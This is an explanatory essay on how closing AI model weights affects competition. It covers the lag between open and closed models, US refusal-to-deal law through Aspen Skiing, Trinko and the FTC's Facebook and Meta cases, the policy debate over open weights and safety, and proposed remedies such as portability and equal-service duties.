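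How much a developer gains by closing its models also depends on how soon someone else publishes one as good. Mozilla estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the evaluator METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. The research group Epoch AI estimates a lag of about four months, using a broader index of capabilities. By Mozilla's figures, the leading closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the leading open one. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but it takes the underlying scores from others.

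A lag of four months leaves a developer little time to exploit customers who can wait. But this lag is an average, and the gap is wider in some kinds of work. In expert-graded professional tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. In a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%. A law firm that searches long case files needs these abilities, so an open model may not yet be a real alternative for its hardest work.

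The short lag also depends on other developers continuing to release open models. Seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's August top ten came from Chinese companies. If those companies followed Meta and kept their best models closed, the gap would presumably widen, and every customer that now relies on an open alternative would lose some bargaining power. Alderson fears this outcome. One developer whom Osmani quotes thought Meta had set its prices low in response to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

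The most direct test would be what Llama's users did after April 2026, but the evidence on this is poor. *Life After Llama* reports concern among developers who had built on the models, and Osmani found that many of them felt Meta's move as a loss. These reactions don't show whether they stayed on old weights, paid for Muse Spark or went elsewhere. OpenRouter's rankings suggest that developers who want open weights now mostly use Chinese models, but the rankings don't track individual customers over time. Meta also gave these developers another option, Muse Spark Open, six months after its April move, so they were only briefly without a recent large Meta model to download.

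### The cases compared

| Developer | Did openness win users? | Did it then restrict access? | Were customers unable to leave cheaply? | Did it shut out rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes, then partly reopened | Probably not, but where Llama users went is unknown | No sign of it, though larger hosts now need Meta's agreement |
| Alibaba | Yes | Partly: some models are API-only | Unknown | No sign of it |
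| Moonshot | Yes | Barely: large products must show the model's name | Probably not | No |
| Mistral | Yes | Partly, and it still publishes large models | Unknown | No sign of it |
| OpenAI | Mostly researchers | Yes, then published gpt-oss | Probably not when it closed | Not by withholding weights; its move against Cursor concerned a hosted service |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No: its licences loosened, but its hosted prices rose | Probably not, since others can host its weights | No |

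## What does the warning mean for competition law and open-weight policy?

US competition law rarely punishes a firm for closing what it once left open. *Exclusionary Conduct* (Shapiro, 2005), the testimony Holyoak cited, argues that the law sometimes should.

### Shapiro's exception

A firm refuses to deal when it decides not to supply a rival or customer. Shapiro's main example was a dominant firm that makes an input, uses it in its own product and sells it to nobody else. He thought this should never be illegal. A firm ordered to sell could name an absurd price, so a court would also have to cap the price, and courts are bad at that. The price one division of the firm charges another is an accounting figure that the firm can change, and nobody can observe what a separate monopolist would have charged. Even a sensible cap might achieve little, because the rival would still depend on the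 monopolist and cheap access would weaken everyone's reason to develop an alternative.

Shapiro found these objections much weaker when a firm had become dominant partly through open policies that other companies relied on, and had then worsened its terms. Firms don't need the profit from exploiting that reliance as an incentive, because it comes on top of the normal reward for innovation, and the fear of exploitation discourages others from investing. A court setting the price could also start from the terms the firm used to offer.

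Shapiro wanted courts to ask why such a firm changed its terms and whether customers would gain or lose in the long run, rather than presume that it had done wrong. Higher costs or a better product could justify the change. He expected this to be especially hard to judge when a firm changed its policy and launched an improved product at the same time.

AI developers usually close a model line by launching a new model, as Meta did, so a court would have to separate what customers pay for quality from what they pay because they cannot easily switch. The old terms are also a poor guide when the old price was zero, since a court is unlikely to order a company to give away every later model. They are more useful for a hosted service, where the earlier prices and usage limits are on record.

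### *Aspen Skiing* and *Trinko*

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies, forbids firms from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out competitors instead of offering something better. Two Supreme Court decisions largely determine when a refusal to deal violates this rule.

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) helps a plaintiff. A company that owned three of the four ski resorts in Aspen, Colorado, had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The ticket was profitable and popular, but the company ended it and refused to honour its rival's vouchers even at full retail price. The Court upheld the verdict against the company because a jury could conclude that it had given up short-term profit to hurt a smaller competitor.

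In *Trinko* (2004), which concerned the telephone company Verizon, the Court confirmed that even a monopolist may generally refuse to help its rivals, and placed *Aspen Skiing* near the outer limit of liability. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *Federal Trade Commission v. Facebook, Inc* (2021) how judges have since combined the two decisions into a test with three conditions:

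1. The monopolist had earlier dealt with the rival voluntarily, and presumably at a profit.
2. It still sells the same product to other, similar customers.
3. It gave up short-term profit by stopping, for no conceivable reason except to exclude competition.

A developer that withholds the weights of its next model would probably pass this test. It never supplied those weights to anyone, so it is not treating a rival worse than other customers, and it expects to earn more by closing. Shapiro criticised the profit condition because a firm that exploits its customers' reliance usually profits straight away, so a rule that requires a sacrifice of profit will miss most of the conduct that worried him.

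Cutting a rival off from a hosted model fits the test better. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, it stopped supplying an existing customer while continuing to sell to others. But a plaintiff would have had to prove that Anthropic was a monopolist and that it gave up revenue purely to weaken a competitor.

### What happened to the Facebook claim

Khan cited the government's case against Facebook as a precedent, and its facts resemble the pattern the FTC staff warned about. According to the FTC's complaint, Facebook invited outside developers to build on its platform and in 2010 gave them new APIs, one of which let people find their Facebook friends inside other apps. This helped developers gain users and gave Facebook more data. By July 2012, one set of tools was sending Facebook nearly a billion pieces of social data a day.

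Facebook then tightened its rules, and in 2013 it barred apps that copied its core functions from using the APIs to promote themselves or export data. The FTC alleged that Circle, a local social network, had been adding 600,000 to 800,000 users a day when Facebook cut it off, and that its daily sign-ups then fell to nearly zero.

The District Court dismissed the complaint in June 2021. The FTC had alleged that Facebook held more than 60% of the market, but had not explained how it measured shares of a free service. The court added that Facebook's policy of refusing access to competitors was lawful in itself, and that blocking the video app Vine hours after its launch was also lawful because Vine had never had access. Some of the other cut-offs might have been illegal because Facebook had previously given those apps access, but they all dated from 2013. The FTC sued in December 2020 under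 a statute that only allows a court to stop violations that are under way or about to occur.

The FTC's claim about developer access failed. The agency filed a new complaint, and in 2022 the court let it proceed over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp but barred the agency from gathering evidence on developer access. Boasberg (2024), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, then gave Meta judgment on the access claim without a trial. In 2021 the same judge had dismissed similar claims from a group of states, and an appeals court upheld that dismissal in 2023.

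The FTC also lost the rest of the case. After a six-week trial, the judge ruled on 18 November 2025 that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube and lacked monopoly power in a market that included them, according to JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*. He required proof of current monopoly power. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that whether Meta had held such power in the past did not affect the outcome.

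On 20 January 2026, the FTC announced that it would appeal its loss to Meta (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). It argues that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued (Law360, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument by 27 August, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta. Even a win would probably do little for the access claim, because the FTC mentioned only the two acquisitions when it announced the appeal.

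Khan's other precedent, Google, shows an easier route for plaintiffs. In August 2024, a judge on the same court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Courts are tougher on a monopolist that restricts others' dealings with its rivals than on one that refuses to help a rival. An AI developer would therefore take a greater legal risk by requiring cloud companies that offer its model to drop competing ones than by ending open releases.

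### What an AI case would have to prove

A plaintiff would first have to show monopoly power. It could do this directly, with evidence that the developer had kept its prices well above the competitive level without losing the market to rivals, but such evidence is rare. Plaintiffs usually define a market instead and show that the defendant has a dominant share of it, protected by barriers that keep new competitors out. Courts have generally looked for a share of at least 60% to 65%.

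The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described a common way to define a market in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Economists ask whether a single firm that controlled a group of products could profitably impose a small but lasting price rise or slightly worse terms. If one firm owned every leading closed model and raised prices a little, some customers would move to Kimi or DeepSeek. If enough left to make the increase unprofitable, the market would have to include open models, and no single developer would come close to 60% of it. A plaintiff might do better with a narrower market, such as models for the hardest legal work, where even Harvey reportedly still needs Anthropic's Opus.

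Market share is hard to measure when model weights are free, as it is for free social networks. A developer's share could look very different when measured by downloads, by the amount of text its models process or by revenue.

The plaintiff would also need evidence that the closure excluded rivals, and would have to sue quickly. The FTC could avoid part of the timing problem by bringing the case before its own administrative judge, since that procedure covers past violations. The Justice Department has broader powers to seek court orders. Both agencies would still have to prove a monopoly.

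Sceptics see this as the right result. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, and the law professor Jonathan Barnett argue that AI markets are competitive and that early intervention is premature. Customers' rapid move to open models is good evidence that the markets are competitive. The usual reply is that action after a market has consolidated comes too late. The Facebook case lends some support to each side. TikTok became a serious competitor without a court's help, but that did not help the apps that lost access in 2013, and the final ruling on access came 11 years after the cut-offs.

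The sceptics are right that current evidence would not support a monopoly case against any AI developer, but that is no reason for governments to delay less burdensome protections. The judge's doubts about the access claim led Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, to conclude that Congress needed to legislate.

### Do open weights spread power or concentrate it?

Many companies see open weights as the best protection against dependence on a few suppliers. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open models, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). In response, Nvidia organised an open letter, which Microsoft published on 24 July as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 2 August the software developer Simon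 Willison had counted 235 signatories.

The signatories argue that customers want to avoid being "locked into a single provider", and that open weights let them keep control of their data and what they build. They also warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, shared training data and testing tools, and not to restrict open models prematurely.

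Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) are more doubtful. In *Open (For) Business*, they argue that openness can itself entrench large firms, because the same firms still control the computing power, data and routes to customers after a model's release. A large company can also use open tools to set the standards that others build on, and then benefit from their unpaid improvements.

The list of signatories gives this argument some support. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run open models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent those chips out. All five gain when more people use free weights. Meta signed too, although it keeps its best models closed. In the letter, no signatory promised to publish its next model.

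The FTC staff's warning is compatible with both positions. A company that downloads a model depends less on the developer for that version, as the signatories say. If thousands of companies build their tools around one model family, its developer gains influence over what they use next, as Widder and colleagues fear. The developer's ability to exploit that influence depends on whether someone else offers a comparable model that those companies can easily adopt.

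### The safety case for withholding weights

A developer may also have a good reason to keep a model closed, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in a July 2026 statement after declining to sign the letter. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. But a developer can't withdraw published weights, and can hardly monitor or limit their use. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. The letter's signatories accept that weights can't be recalled, but think that wide access helps defenders more.

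Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic also wants to prevent China from getting powerful chips and to stop large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one.

In the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while seeking to ban what makes open models good. He regards distillation as a form of learning, not theft, and points out that Anthropic trained on other people's work and has released no open models. He adds that restrictions would lead developers in other countries to build on non-American models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a similar complaint about distillation and considers Anthropic's argument about China a matter of US policy, not safety.

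Anthropic's concern about weapons may be valid despite its commercial interest, and Masnick's criticism of distillation policy does not answer that concern. The distillation proposal would affect competition more directly than the testing proposal. Amodei says distillation helps bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, so stopping it would probably widen that gap and benefit developers of closed models.

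Safety also complicates any legal claim, because a plaintiff must show that a refusal to deal had no purpose except exclusion. A developer that could plausibly say its new model was too dangerous to publish would probably win. Independent tests would make that defence easier to check. If they found the model harmless, the developer would need another explanation for closing it.

### Comparing the remedies

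| Remedy | What it would prevent | What it would not prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable licences | New restrictions on weights already published | Closure of the next model | No way to withdraw permission if a model proves dangerous |
| Advance notice | Surprise price rises and cut-offs | The change itself | Slower changes |
| Portability | Lock-in through stored data and tool formats | The need to test and retrain on another model | Engineering work and smaller early discounts |
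| Several independent open developers | Dependence on one company's decisions | A general move to closed models | Computing power and training data for each developer |
| Openness mandates | Withholding of the models they cover | High charges for hosting | Weaker incentives and greater risk of misuse |
| Equal-service duties | Worse service for rivals than for a provider's own products | Price rises for all outside customers | Regular audits and disputes about them |

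Irrevocable licences already exist, including Apache 2.0, which Meta used for Muse Glimmer. Notice and portability are fairly cheap, and a government could require them without proving that anyone has a monopoly. They would also make lock-in less profitable, which would shrink the early discounts that those profits fund.

A notice rule would need an exception for emergencies. In June 2026, a US export-control order restricted access to two of Anthropic's hosted models by nationality. Anthropic could not practically enforce that on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, The Next Web reported. Customers lost access even though Anthropic had not wanted to withdraw the models. Downloaded weights would have kept working, which would help businesses but worry people who think it must be possible to shut off a dangerous model.

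Openness mandates carry more risk. Apart from the "openness trap" that Xu and colleagues describe, a strict rule could discourage a developer from releasing a model at all. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study a developer that chooses a level of openness ω between 0 and 1 and pays a penalty p if ω falls below a legal threshold θ. Another firm then improves the model from performance α₀ to α₁. The developer's profit is

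[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p (if ω < θ)

Here δ is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is the benefit to its reputation from an open one, and c is the cost of running the model. The cost of releasing a model openly and safely is α₀ω, which is higher for a stronger model. Qiu and colleagues find that developers generally prefer to close their models as those models improve.

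Suppose, for example, that α₀ = 1, δ = 0.5, and ε and c are both 0.1. The developer then earns about 0.4 from an almost entirely closed model, before any penalty, but loses about 0.46 if it opens the model enough to meet a threshold of 0.7. A penalty above 0.4 would therefore not make the developer open its model, because it would lose less by releasing nothing. Other values give other results, and the formula leaves out rivals, whose releases might force the developer to respond.

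Equal-service duties target providers that keep their APIs open at the same price but give rivals slower responses, more errors or later access to new features. *The Inference Bottleneck*, by Gaston Besanson and Marcelo Celani, proposes three duties. A provider would have to give outside customers the same quality of service as its own competing products, keep records of how its models choose between its own tools and other companies', and offer similar buyers similar terms. The duties would apply only if many products depended on the provider, switching was costly, close substitutes were clearly worse and the provider competed with its own customers.

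An auditor would compare response times and error rates for the provider's own assistant and its rivals in the same region, under the same load and on the same service tier. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating a gap of more than about 15% that lasts over a seven-day window. For example, if 95% of requests from the provider's assistant finish within 2 seconds, but a rival's take up to 2.4 seconds, the gap is 20%. The provider could still justify the gap, for instance if its assistant runs in the same building as the model.

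These duties would catch conduct that a court might never notice. But a provider could satisfy them and still squeeze rivals by raising the API price for every outside customer, since it does not really pay that price for its own products. The duties also need a regulator with technical staff. They fit better with European law, which already imposes special obligations on dominant platforms, than with US law after *Trinko*.

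Several independent open developers would protect customers most broadly, because a customer could download another good model without having to prove anything in court. The US government could also undermine this remedy most easily. Most of the popular open models come from Chinese companies, so restricting them without helping others to replace them would strengthen the American developers best placed to stop releasing their model weights.
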